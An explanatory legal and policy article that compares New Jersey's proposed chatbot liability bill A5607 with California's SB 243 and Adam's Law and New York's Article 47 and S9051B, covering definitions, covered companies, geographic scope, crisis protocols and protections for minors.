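# New Jersey bill A5607 compared with the California and New York companion chatbot laws

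## The New Jersey bill and the laws it is compared with

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607, now before a General Assembly committee, would regulate AI chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer people in conversational language. It would make every chatbot a product under liability law, so that users who are harmed could sue the companies behind it much as they would sue the maker of a faulty appliance. It would also restrict what those companies do with users' conversations. California and New York already regulate chatbots, but their laws mainly cover a narrower class called companion chatbots.

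A companion chatbot is one able or designed to sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship with its user, such as by simulating a friend or partner. Each statute defines the term differently, and the wording matters because people also confide in general-purpose assistants. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* describes California and New York as the first states to impose special obligations on companion chatbots. Maine, Texas and Utah had already passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York and California added a requirement for a crisis protocol, an operator's procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm.

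Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. In an ordinary injury suit, the plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing or selling its product. Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to prove the injury and its cause, and in a product case normally a defect in design, manufacture or warnings, but the company cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. A5607 leans toward strict liability. Giella (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that a company could owe damages under the bill even if it had exercised all reasonable care.

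A private right of action lets a person harmed by a violation sue under the statute directly. Legislatures often leave enforcement to a public official such as the attorney general instead, and the statute then goes unenforced if that official does not act. California's SB 243 has a private right of action, and Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls it the first AI chatbot law to provide one expressly. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) notes that New York's companion law has none. A statute can provide this right without declaring chatbots to be products, as SB 243 does, or the reverse. A5607 would do both.

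### Five measures and their dates

- November 5, 2025: New York's AI companion law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, this made New York the first state to regulate "emotionally responsive" companion chatbots.
- January 1, 2026: SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it on October 13, 2025, as Nalaschi (2026), in *Analyzing the New AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, records.
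- September 10, 2026: California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which expands the state's protections for minors who use chatbots. Its requirements, in the summary of Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, include documented risk assessments, default settings that only a parent can change, and age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor).
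- October 5, 2026: A5607 arrived in the New Jersey General Assembly. It is still a bill.
- October 28, 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed S9051B, which restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, as Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Technology and business groups opposed both of the autumn laws. A committee analysis for the California Assembly records that trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless the legislature amended it, because they found its obligations too prescriptive. TechNet, an industry group, objected separately that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's bill, acknowledged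 heavy opposition from technology and business groups. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that he responded by pointing to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT.

A governor's signature makes a bill law, but companies only have to comply once the law takes effect. SB 243 took effect 80 days after it was signed. S9051B has been signed but is not yet in effect, so a company that offers a New York teenager one of the twelve restricted features in December 2026 does not yet violate S9051B, though it may well violate Article 47, which has applied for more than a year. California statutes signed in September ordinarily take effect on the following January 1, unless the bill sets another date. A5607 has not been signed and has no effective date, and its text can still change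 in committee. Saying that New Jersey is stricter than New York therefore compares a proposal with one law that is in effect (Article 47) and one that is not yet in effect (S9051B).

### Where the text came from

A5607 adapts a model bill, a template that advocacy groups write for legislators to copy and adjust. Three people wrote the model bill: Ben Winters, director of AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America; Kara Williams, counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); and Brendan Bouffard, a staff attorney at Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They published it in January 2026 and revised it in June.

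Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) argue in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that chatbots are "products, not people", so the companies that make and release them should answer for the harm they cause, "just like a charger that starts a fire". On that basis, their template covers all users and all chatbots, whereas the state laws began with companion chatbots. They also point to recent lawsuits, which they say concern adults as well as children. They say they borrowed language from existing laws and proposals where they could, and took into account the constitutional challenges that industry groups have brought against other technology laws.

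The slogan slightly misstates the dispute, since hardly anyone on the other side maintains that a chatbot is a person. Giella notes that AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools. The bill has to overcome that description because strict product liability grew up around goods, and courts have been slower to extend it to services. The comparison with chargers and airbags assumes that chatbots are products, which A5607 would establish by statute.

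More than 70 organizations endorsed the template, according to Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). The endorsers cross political lines and include National Nurses United and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

New Jersey appears to have used the January version of the template, judging by the bill's official statement, a plain-language summary reprinted in Pizarro's *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (2026). Like the January text, the bill as summarized has providers assess their chatbots for risks every month and limits "profiling" by personality or behavior. The June revision, Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), replaced this term with "emotional profiling" and dropped the monthly schedule in favor of at least quarterly publication. It also added a duty, not mentioned in the official statement,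 to switch off for minors any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use or grave harm such as a suicide attempt. A5607 differs from both versions on at least one point. It would generally let providers keep chat logs (the record of what a user typed and what the chatbot answered) for two years, while the January template allowed ten and the June one five. The template therefore shows what the sponsors started from but is an unreliable guide to what A5607 contains.

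Other legislatures have taken up the same idea. In Illinois, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) on February 10, 2026. Its liability wording is very close to the template's. Representative Valerie Foushee introduced a federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), in July. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills that state legislators introduced this year.

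### The vote of October 19 and the steps left

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen sponsor A5607, with Anthony Angelozzi as co-sponsor. Danielsen chairs the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee, which took up the bill two weeks after its introduction and approved it on October 19 by a vote of five to one, with one abstention.

Danielsen told the committee that the bill was meant to make the chatbot explicitly a product under the liability framework, so that its provider takes care not to cause injury. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey Citizen Action, said that chatbots affect people of all ages and that the state could not rely on technology executives' promises. According to EPIC, Williams, who wrote the template with two others, told the committee that the bill would limit how far providers can exploit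 users' personal data and, "equally important", would set up a robust liability framework.

The doubters were less specific. Paul Kanitra, a Republican, compared the effort to "cavemen on the side who didn't discover fire" trying to stamp it out, and abstained. Antwan McClellan, also a Republican, voted no, but Pizarro gives no reason for the vote. Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes but admitted to "certain reservations". The only concrete problem Pizarro reports is that the bill's geographic scope was still unclear when the committee advanced it, which is a fair concern for a state law about online services that people can use from anywhere.

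The hearing was a weak test of the bill. The supporters whose testimony made the news came from two of the organizations that had written the template, and the coverage mentions no witness from the industry. EPIC's written testimony, which Giella quotes, lists harms including self-harm, financial scams and unhealthy emotional attachment, and calls chatbots "almost entirely unregulated". That is an overstatement for the country as a whole. Connecticut's legislature passed a companion chatbot law in May 2026 that would make it the seventh state with one, after New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa, by the count in DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026). EPIC's description is closer to accurate for general-purpose chatbots used by adults.

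After the vote, the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained when Giella wrote on November 17. The committee must release it, with or without amendments, before the full Assembly can vote. The Senate would then have to pass it, and Governor Mikie Sherrill would have to sign or veto it. Giella does not mention a companion bill in the Senate, which would let both chambers work on the measure at once. The current legislature sits until January 2028, so the bill will not lapse at the end of the year.

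Two other New Jersey Assembly bills are easy to mistake for A5607, but neither is a version of it. A5090, the GAI Accountability Act, dates from May 2026 and would penalize generative AI platforms that fail to prevent specified harmful conduct. FastDemocracy's *A 5272* (2026) lists A5272 as introduced on June 15. That bill would set safety requirements for operators of AI companions, so it is closer in subject to the California and New York laws than A5607 is.

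### Commentary in November 2026

According to a headline in the National Law Review, an online publication for lawyers, the bill would make chatbots products and "impose strict liability" on the companies that provide them. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* (2026), posted on November 9, reproduces the opening of the article without naming its author or a law firm. The bill's official statement never uses the words "strict liability". It states only that a chatbot counts as a product in a product liability action and that its provider has a duty to ensure that using it does not injure a user. The headline is still a natural reading of the bill, because reasonable care would be no defense.

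Some of the November coverage was critical. Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, repeated a warning that the ABA Journal had reported from a commentator named Christie. In the passage EPIC excerpted from *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* (2026), the warning is that the bill's statutory damages would create outsized exposure to litigation. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation, $5,000 under A5607, that a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss of that size. A chatbot with many users could commit the same violation many times, so the total could be very large. Reclaim the Net, a site that campaigns on free speech and privacy, asked in its headline what the bill would cost in privacy, which sounds odd because the bill consists largely of privacy rules. The same article, in EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy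 Cost?* (2026), gave EPIC's reason for wanting strong liability, which is that the major companies have repeatedly shown they will not voluntarily put safety ahead of profit.

Giella compared the bill with other measures in the most detail. New Jersey's A5090 gives companies a defense if they made reasonable efforts to prevent violations, and Giella compared this with the similar defense that A5607 would take away from them when a user is injured. Giella also found A5607 broader than California's SB 243 and New York's companion law, because it would cover customer service and productivity chatbots, and businesses that distribute chatbots as well as those that develop them. Giella quoted Ross Barnes, founder of the British AI consulting firm Galahad, who thinks companies would build to the strictest state's standard rather than "run fifty versions". Barnes approves of treating chatbots as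 products but wants the rules to focus on how companies deploy and supervise them, because the technology changes every quarter.

Giella compares A5607 with only the two older state laws. By November 17, the governors of California and New York had also signed stricter laws, and the New Jersey bill looks less consistently ahead of those. For example, Adam's Law requires age assurance, which the official statement of A5607 does not mention.

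## Which chatbots and which companies are covered

A5607 would cover more kinds of chatbot and more kinds of company than any of the four enacted laws, although New York's S9051B comes close. Coverage depends on the definitions, so companies lobby hard over them. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

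### New Jersey's definition

The official statement of A5607 uses "chatbot" and "chatbot provider" without defining them, and the news coverage doesn't quote the bill's definitions either. The nearest guide is the January template, in which Winters and colleagues define a chatbot as any "artificial intelligence, algorithmic, or automated system" that generates information by text, audio, image or video in a way that simulates interpersonal interaction or conversation.

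This test is easy to meet. The words "algorithmic" and "automated" could cover even an older program that picks its replies by rule and isn't AI in the current sense. A chatbot can meet the test whatever its purpose, and whether or not it remembers its users or people grow attached to it. The template also defines a user as any natural person, regardless of age, so an employee using a chatbot at work and a teenager using one at home are both users.

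The template's definition has no exclusions, and the official statement of A5607 mentions none. According to Giella, the bill would cover the customer service and productivity bots that California and New York mostly leave out, as well as general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. The sponsors could still add an exception, such as one for video games, but no account of the bill so far mentions one.

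### California's definition

SB 243 put its definitions in section 22601 of California's Business and Professions Code. A companion chatbot there is an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It has a natural language interface, so people can write or speak to it in ordinary language.
- It gives adaptive, human-like responses to what the user puts in.
- It is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

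Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) likewise describes the law as covering systems "capable of sustaining a relationship". A test based on capability is broader than one based on purpose, because a chatbot that a company intends for homework and recipes can still be capable of meeting a user's social needs.

The section then excludes three kinds of product, each on a condition:

- **Business tools:** bots used only for customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance.
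- **Video game characters:** bots that can reply only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics.
- **Voice assistants:** stand-alone speakers with a voice-activated assistant, provided that they do not sustain a relationship across interactions or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

A product that fails one of these conditions is not automatically a companion chatbot. It still has to meet the main definition.

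SB 243 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Adam's Law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot, rather than a platform, available to a user in the state. It exempts colleges and universities that offer a companion chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and organizations that offer one exclusively to their own personnel for use at work. Most of its duties fall only on operators that allow children to use the chatbot. An operator that does not allow children to use it is still subject to the age assurance rules and must publish a description of how it complies with them.

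### New York's two definitions

Article 47 uses the term "AI companion", which New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) sets out as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user. The relationship can be intimate, romantic or platonic. The system has to simulate it by doing all of the following:

- retaining information on earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
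- asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins these three features with "and," so a system must have all of them to be an AI companion. Article 47 also excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, strictly to give information about its products, or solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance, too. Unlike California, New York did not exclude game characters or voice assistants. It had less need to, because few of them would have all three features.

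An operator is anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user, and a user is anyone who uses one for personal use within the state.

New York's new law on minors has a much wider definition. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to a "covered AI companion", which is any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs. Despite the name, this describes practically every modern chatbot, including those that don't simulate a relationship, remember the user or ask about feelings.

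S9051B also replaces Article 47's exclusions with narrower exemptions. A customer service bot is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", and the same condition applies to tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Only a business's internal tools are exempt without meeting it. The condition can be hard to meet because companies now often build service bots on general-purpose models and instruct them to stay on topic, and persistent users can sometimes get them to ignore those instructions. S9051B does not specify whether a bot that is only instructed to refuse off-topic requests counts as "unable".

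### Is a general-purpose assistant already a companion?

If SB 243 and Article 47 already cover ChatGPT and its competitors, A5607 adds much less than its supporters suggest. Both laws have been read broadly and narrowly, and coverage may differ between the two states because California's test is based on what a system can do, while New York's is based on what it is designed to do. Legislators elsewhere face a similar choice over therapy chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) lists bills in Alabama and Oklahoma that cover only systems intentionally designed or modified for counseling or similar support. Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana instead cover systems that simulate a therapist's conversation and lead the user reasonably to believe that the system is providing treatment.

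An assistant might remember past conversations, recall that the user's father is ill, and reply warmly when the user mentions it. The argument that California's law covers such an assistant starts from the word "capable" in the law's definition of a companion chatbot. The assistant's responses are adaptive and human-like, its memory lets it sustain a relationship, and many people confide in such products. The exclusion for business tools does not exempt the assistant, because it applies only to bots used solely for the listed purposes. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), a client alert published before the governor signed SB 243, warned companies deploying AI assistants of regulatory obligations and litigation risk.

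The exclusions also support the broad reading. The legislature excluded smart speakers, which are general-purpose products, only if they do not sustain a relationship or tend to elicit emotional responses. That condition would have little point if the definition covered only apps sold as virtual friends. The exemptions in Adam's Law suggest the same thing. They would be useful mainly for general assistants, which many universities and employers provide, since few provide simulated romantic partners.

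On the narrow reading, "meeting a user's social needs" must mean more than being friendly. Otherwise, the law would cover nearly any fluent chatbot, and the word "companion" would not narrow its scope. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) also lends this reading some support, describing companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate friendships or romances, and fulfill social needs.

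However, this is weak evidence of what SB 243 means, because the committee was analyzing a later bill and section 22601 does not mention marketing. Other committees described the field differently that year. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to generative AI tools that "simulate human connection", while California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes SB 243 as imposing duties on "chatbot platforms". SB 243's wording probably does cover an assistant with memory and a warm manner. A company has a better argument that its assistant is not covered if the assistant starts afresh in every conversation.

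The broad reading is harder to support for Article 47. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* argues for it, claiming that the definition covers chatbots that act as companions as well as those designed to be companions. But the statute's wording is "designed to simulate", so a chatbot's behavior matters mainly as evidence of its design. Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* is too narrow in describing the law as covering systems "marketed as" companions, because the statute mentions marketing only in the exclusion for efficiency, research and technical tools.

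A general assistant will often not ask unprompted emotional questions. If a user writes that she had a terrible day and the assistant asks what happened, the question is arguably part of a direct response. If she asks for a soup recipe and the assistant, drawing on its memory, first asks how she is coping with her divorce, the question goes beyond a direct response. Article 47 does not specify how often a system has to ask such questions, and an update could change whether an assistant meets the definition. The company could also rely on the exclusion for products "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency or research, which is easier to satisfy than California's "only". This argument would be less convincing from a company that also advertises its assistant as someone to talk to.

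S9051B makes the narrow reading of Article 47 more plausible. Its definition "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion, which suggests that New York's legislators thought the older category left out many chatbots. The scope of S9051B itself is hardly disputed. Brinsa concludes that the law can cover general-purpose assistants, and that every user gets the child's version until the operator establishes that the user is an adult. According to Bloomberg Government, the Business Council of New York State objected to the definition while S9051B was still a bill.

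New Jersey's bill therefore differs less from the other two states' laws in coverage than the terms "all chatbots" and "companion chatbots" suggest. California probably regulates the leading assistants to some extent already, and New York will from January. A5607 would clearly go further than either law in covering customer service bots, workplace tools and companies that offer someone else's chatbot.

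### Companies that distribute or embed someone else's chatbot

Many businesses offer chatbots that run on another company's AI. A hotel might buy its chatbot from a software vendor, which pays a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model. The template defines a chatbot provider as any person "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", and Giella describes A5607's coverage in nearly the same terms. The hotel makes the chatbot available and the vendor creates it, so both would be providers. An app store that carries a companion app would seem to be distributing it in the ordinary sense.

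Giella reports that a provider could also be liable under A5607 even if it did not directly distribute the chatbot to the injured user. A developer could therefore be liable even if the user dealt only with the hotel. The hotel could also have to pay damages for a fault in software it did not write.

The developer's position is less certain if it supplies only the model. The template defines a "model" separately, as the system underlying a chatbot. A company that sells access to a model, or publishes one for anyone to download, could argue that it created a model and that someone else created the chatbot. But developers usually train these models to hold conversations before releasing them, and "otherwise making available" is a very broad phrase. A court would need A5607's exact wording to settle this, and the sponsors could address it in an amendment.

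The template also places its duties on "a chatbot provider" without dividing them among several providers of the same chatbot. The official statement of A5607 does the same. Under the bill, a provider would have to assess the chatbot for risks every month and let users download their chat logs. The hotel may never hold the logs, and the developer may not know who the guests are. They would presumably divide the work by contract, but nothing in the official statement relieves one provider of a duty because another has agreed to perform it.

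Under California's SB 243, a hotel that puts a companion chatbot on its website most naturally counts as the operator, because it makes the chatbot available to users. A developer that only supplies the underlying model can fairly argue that it is not an operator. The law also leaves some room to argue that a single bot on a company's own website is not a "platform". Adam's Law refers to the chatbot itself, which avoids that argument.

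New York's Article 47 defines an operator as one who "operates for or provides" a companion, which may include a vendor that runs a companion on another company's behalf, whereas S9051B covers only those who provide one. Both definitions list affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners as possible operators, so a company cannot avoid coverage simply by providing the chatbot through a subsidiary. S9051B also defines a "responsible party" as an operator or an individual who controls an operator's compliance, but the term does not appear in its operative sections.

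### Five chatbots under the five measures

The table applies the definitions to five products. The A5607 column is based on Giella's account and the template, so the bill's wording could change those answers. "Yes" means the measure applies to the product, though it may impose few duties.

| Product | A5607 | SB 243 | Adam's Law | Article 47 | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes, but most duties apply only if it allows minors | Yes, if it has all three features | Yes |
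| General assistant with memory | Yes | Probably | Probably, with the same limit | Doubtful; depends on its design and the questions it asks | Yes |
| Hotel concierge bot | Yes | Possibly, if it does more than customer service | Same test as SB 243 | Probably not | Yes, unless it cannot leave its subject |
| Video game character | Probably | Possibly, if it can talk about other things | Same test as SB 243 | Only if it has all three features | Yes, if it uses generative AI |
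| Internal office tool | Probably | No, if used only for work | No, if offered only to personnel for work | No, if used solely for internal purposes | No, if used for internal purposes |

On a literal reading, Article 47 would not cover a companion app that remembers its users and discusses their private lives but never asks an emotional question without a prompt. S9051B would still cover it.

The hotel concierge example comes from Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. The bot remembers repeat guests and asks about their earlier stays, and the hotel hopes they will enjoy the conversation enough to keep talking and perhaps book a longer visit. The firm warned that SB 243 could turn such an assistant into a serious legal liability. The worry is reasonable, but the example is borderline. Asking whether a guest liked the sea view is still customer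 service. If a lonely guest can chat with the bot every night about his marriage, the hotel would find it hard to argue that the bot is used only for customer service, and the bot's memory helps it meet the rest of the definition.

In New York, Article 47 probably would not cover the same hotel, because a question about a previous stay is not obviously emotion-based. S9051B is a greater problem for the hotel, because a concierge chatbot that will also help with a child's algebra homework can respond outside its purpose, which is enough to lose the exemption.

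Whether the game character is covered depends largely on how the studio made it. A shopkeeper who can discuss only swords and potions falls within California's exclusion. If the studio connects the shopkeeper to a language model that will talk about anything, the exclusion no longer applies, and coverage depends on whether the character can meet a player's social needs. New York's S9051B has no exemption for games, so it covers a character that uses generative AI even if the character discusses only the game. It does not cover prewritten dialogue, which is not generative AI. A5607 might cover prewritten dialogue if it keeps the template's reference to "automated" systems, although it is debatable whether a character reciting stored lines "generates" information.

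A5607 and the existing laws differ most clearly on the office tool. None of the four California and New York laws covers it as long as it stays internal. Giella includes productivity chatbots in A5607 without distinguishing those sold to the public from those an employer provides to staff. Under the template's wording, an employer that gives its staff a chatbot is "otherwise making available" one to natural persons, and so becomes a provider. The sponsors may not want this, in which case an exemption like the one in Adam's Law would solve the problem.

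### Users and companies outside the state

The doubt about A5607's geographic scope that Pizarro reported from the committee is understandable, because the official statement never specifies where users or chatbot providers must be. The problem may come from the template. Winters and colleagues left bracketed gaps in it for legislators to fill with local content, but the definitions of "user" and "chatbot provider" have no such gap and don't mention a location.

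The sponsors surely have in mind a user in Newark who talks to a chatbot run from San Francisco. It is less clear whether a user in Philadelphia could invoke the law against a company based in Newark, or whether a New Jersey resident keeps its protection on a trip to Florida. Courts often presume that state legislators meant to regulate matters connected with their own state, which would probably rule out the broadest readings. The Constitution also limits how far one state may regulate commerce in others. But a company can't determine from these two principles exactly which conversations the law covers.

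The enacted laws base coverage on the user's connection with the state, wherever the operator has its headquarters. SB 243 and Adam's Law apply to those who make a chatbot or platform available to "a user in the state", and Article 47 applies to personal use "within the state". These phrases leave some doubt about travelers, since "a user in the state" could mean someone who lives there or someone who is there at the time.

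S9051B has the most precise rule on where it applies. It covers conduct that occurs wholly or partly in New York, and treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically located elsewhere. It therefore covers a New Jersey teenager who opens a chatbot while in Manhattan. The attorney general can act against companies "within or outside the state". Companies would have the burden of knowing roughly where their users are at any moment, but they would know what they have to find out. New Jersey could copy this rule or add the words "in this State" to its definition of a user.

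## What California requires of companion chatbot operators

SB 243 mostly requires operators to give users information. They must tell users that a chatbot is artificial, warn that it may not suit some minors, and point people in crisis toward help. Adam's Law adds rules on how the product works when a child is using it, including how long a session can last. It also repeals SB 243's special duties toward minors but leaves the rest of that law in force.

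### Notices to every user

Section 22602 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that a companion chatbot is not human if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. The test is objective, so a particular user's belief doesn't matter, and this rule requires no notice if no reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

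The section does not specify when, how often, or in what form the notice must appear, and operators have made different choices. Inflection AI promises in its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) to show a notice in a user's first chat with its chatbot, Pi, and again if the user asks. Matchwell, a small company whose "Digital Twins" are companion chatbots, promises in its *Safety Protocols* (2025) to show one during onboarding and in every conversation.

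Section 22604 also requires every operator to disclose to all users, including adults, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The disclosure must appear in the app, the browser or wherever else people access the service. It doesn't have to be "clear and conspicuous" or explain which minors are at risk or why.

### The crisis protocol

An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. These duties apply to users of all ages.

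It is unclear how much conversation about suicide the law allows. Read literally, the law requires a protocol that stops all suicide-related content, including sympathetic replies as well as ones that encourage suicide. The reporting section supports that reading, because it requires operators to report their protocols to "prohibit" chatbot responses about suicidal ideation. Matchwell blocks replies when it detects signs of self-harm and shows crisis numbers instead. Under the protocol Anthropic publishes for Claude, a banner directs the user to crisis services, while Claude stays in the conversation and encourages contact with other people. Anthropic's approach seems kinder and perhaps safer, but it fits the statute's wording less well.

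SB 243 doesn't define "suicidal ideation" either. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A court would have to decide whether that user had expressed suicidal ideation and, if so, whether the operator violated the law by missing it.

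SB 243 also does not specify what should happen after the referral. Many people in crisis will refuse it, and the law leaves open whether the chatbot should repeat the number, ask what is stopping them from calling, or carry on. Oregon's law goes further, requiring "additional intervention" for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*).

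### Users the operator knows are minors

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls SB 243 the first of the enacted companion chatbot laws with protections tailored to minors. Until the end of 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must:

- disclose that the user is interacting with AI, even if no reasonable person would think otherwise;
- remind the user by default, at least every three hours of a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
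- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

SB 243's limit on sexual material covers only images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written sexual role-play with a 15-year-old could avoid both. Olshan summarizes the limit more broadly, as a requirement to block sexually explicit content. The law also requires a break reminder every three hours in a "continuing" interaction but does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the count restarts if a teenager stops for dinner after two and a half hours.

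All three duties depend on what the operator "knows", which the law also leaves undefined. The word most naturally means actual knowledge. According to Tobey and colleagues, most companion chatbot laws also apply when a provider has reason to know that a user is a minor, but California's legislature did not include those words. Operators therefore have little incentive to find out users' ages. One small operator's policy, textwith-me's *Companion Chatbot Safety & Disclosure Policy*, treats a user as a known minor if the user selects "I am under 18" instead of "I am 18 or older", or if trusted signals from a platform indicate it. The operator does not ask for a date of birth, so a 14-year-old who selects "I am 18 or older" gets none of the protections unless a platform signal identifies them as a minor.

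SB 243 doesn't specify whether an operator knows that a user is a minor if the evidence is on its servers but no employee has read it. For example, a user might mention being in eighth grade, or software might estimate that a user is probably under 18.

### Annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention

Beginning July 1, 2027, each operator must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year, and its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, so operators needed to start counting referrals 18 months before the reporting requirement begins. The office will post data from the reports on its website.

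The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) states that the department will use the data to understand the scope of suicide-related issues on these platforms and to make policy recommendations. The referral counts will be a poor basis for that, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the operator's software is sensitive, or that the service is popular. Dividing referrals by users would help, but SB 243 provides that the report "shall include only" the listed items, and the number of users is not one of them.

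Operators will also count different things. Anthropic's banner can appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend, so its total would include people who are not in crisis themselves. Hanson also expects undercounting, because language models often miss passive suicidal thoughts.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, and Hanson knows of no validated, highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. An earlier draft went further, requiring operators to report how often suicidal ideation came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised it, and to undergo regular third-party audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's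 *SB 243*. The legislature dropped the audits in 2025 and brought them back a year later, for children only, in Adam's Law.

### What Adam's Law replaces, and when

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter proposal on minors' use of chatbots in 2025. The following September, he signed Adam's Law as part of a package that also restricted teenagers' use of social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

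The enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces changes SB 243 only by deleting the part of section 22602 on known minors, which required a disclosure, a break reminder and a limit on sexual material. It keeps the general AI notice, the crisis protocol, the suitability warning, the annual report and the right to sue. The new duties toward children are in a separate chapter, sections 21810 to 21818.

| Date | What changes in California |
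|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's duties toward known minors end; the age rule begins |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, mitigation, children's safeguards and limits on children's data begin; SB 243's annual reporting begins |
| January 1, 2028 | First usability tests of safety features are due; the attorney general must have a complaint system for consumers |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits of existing chatbots are due |
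| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

The deletion takes effect on January 1 because it has no delayed start, but the replacement duties do not begin until July 1. For those six months, neither law will require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit images, although the crisis protocol will still cover users of all ages. The gap is probably a drafting oversight. A separate bill to amend section 22602 might have been used to fix it, but GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows that the bill moved to the Assembly's inactive file on August 30.

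### Determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child

Section 21811 of Adam's Law requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections meant for children, regardless of what the operator already knows.

An operator that determines ages starts with California's Digital Age Assurance Act. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a phone or computer's operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer requests a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The developer then counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, which settles most of the argument over what "knows" means for chatbots that people use through an app.

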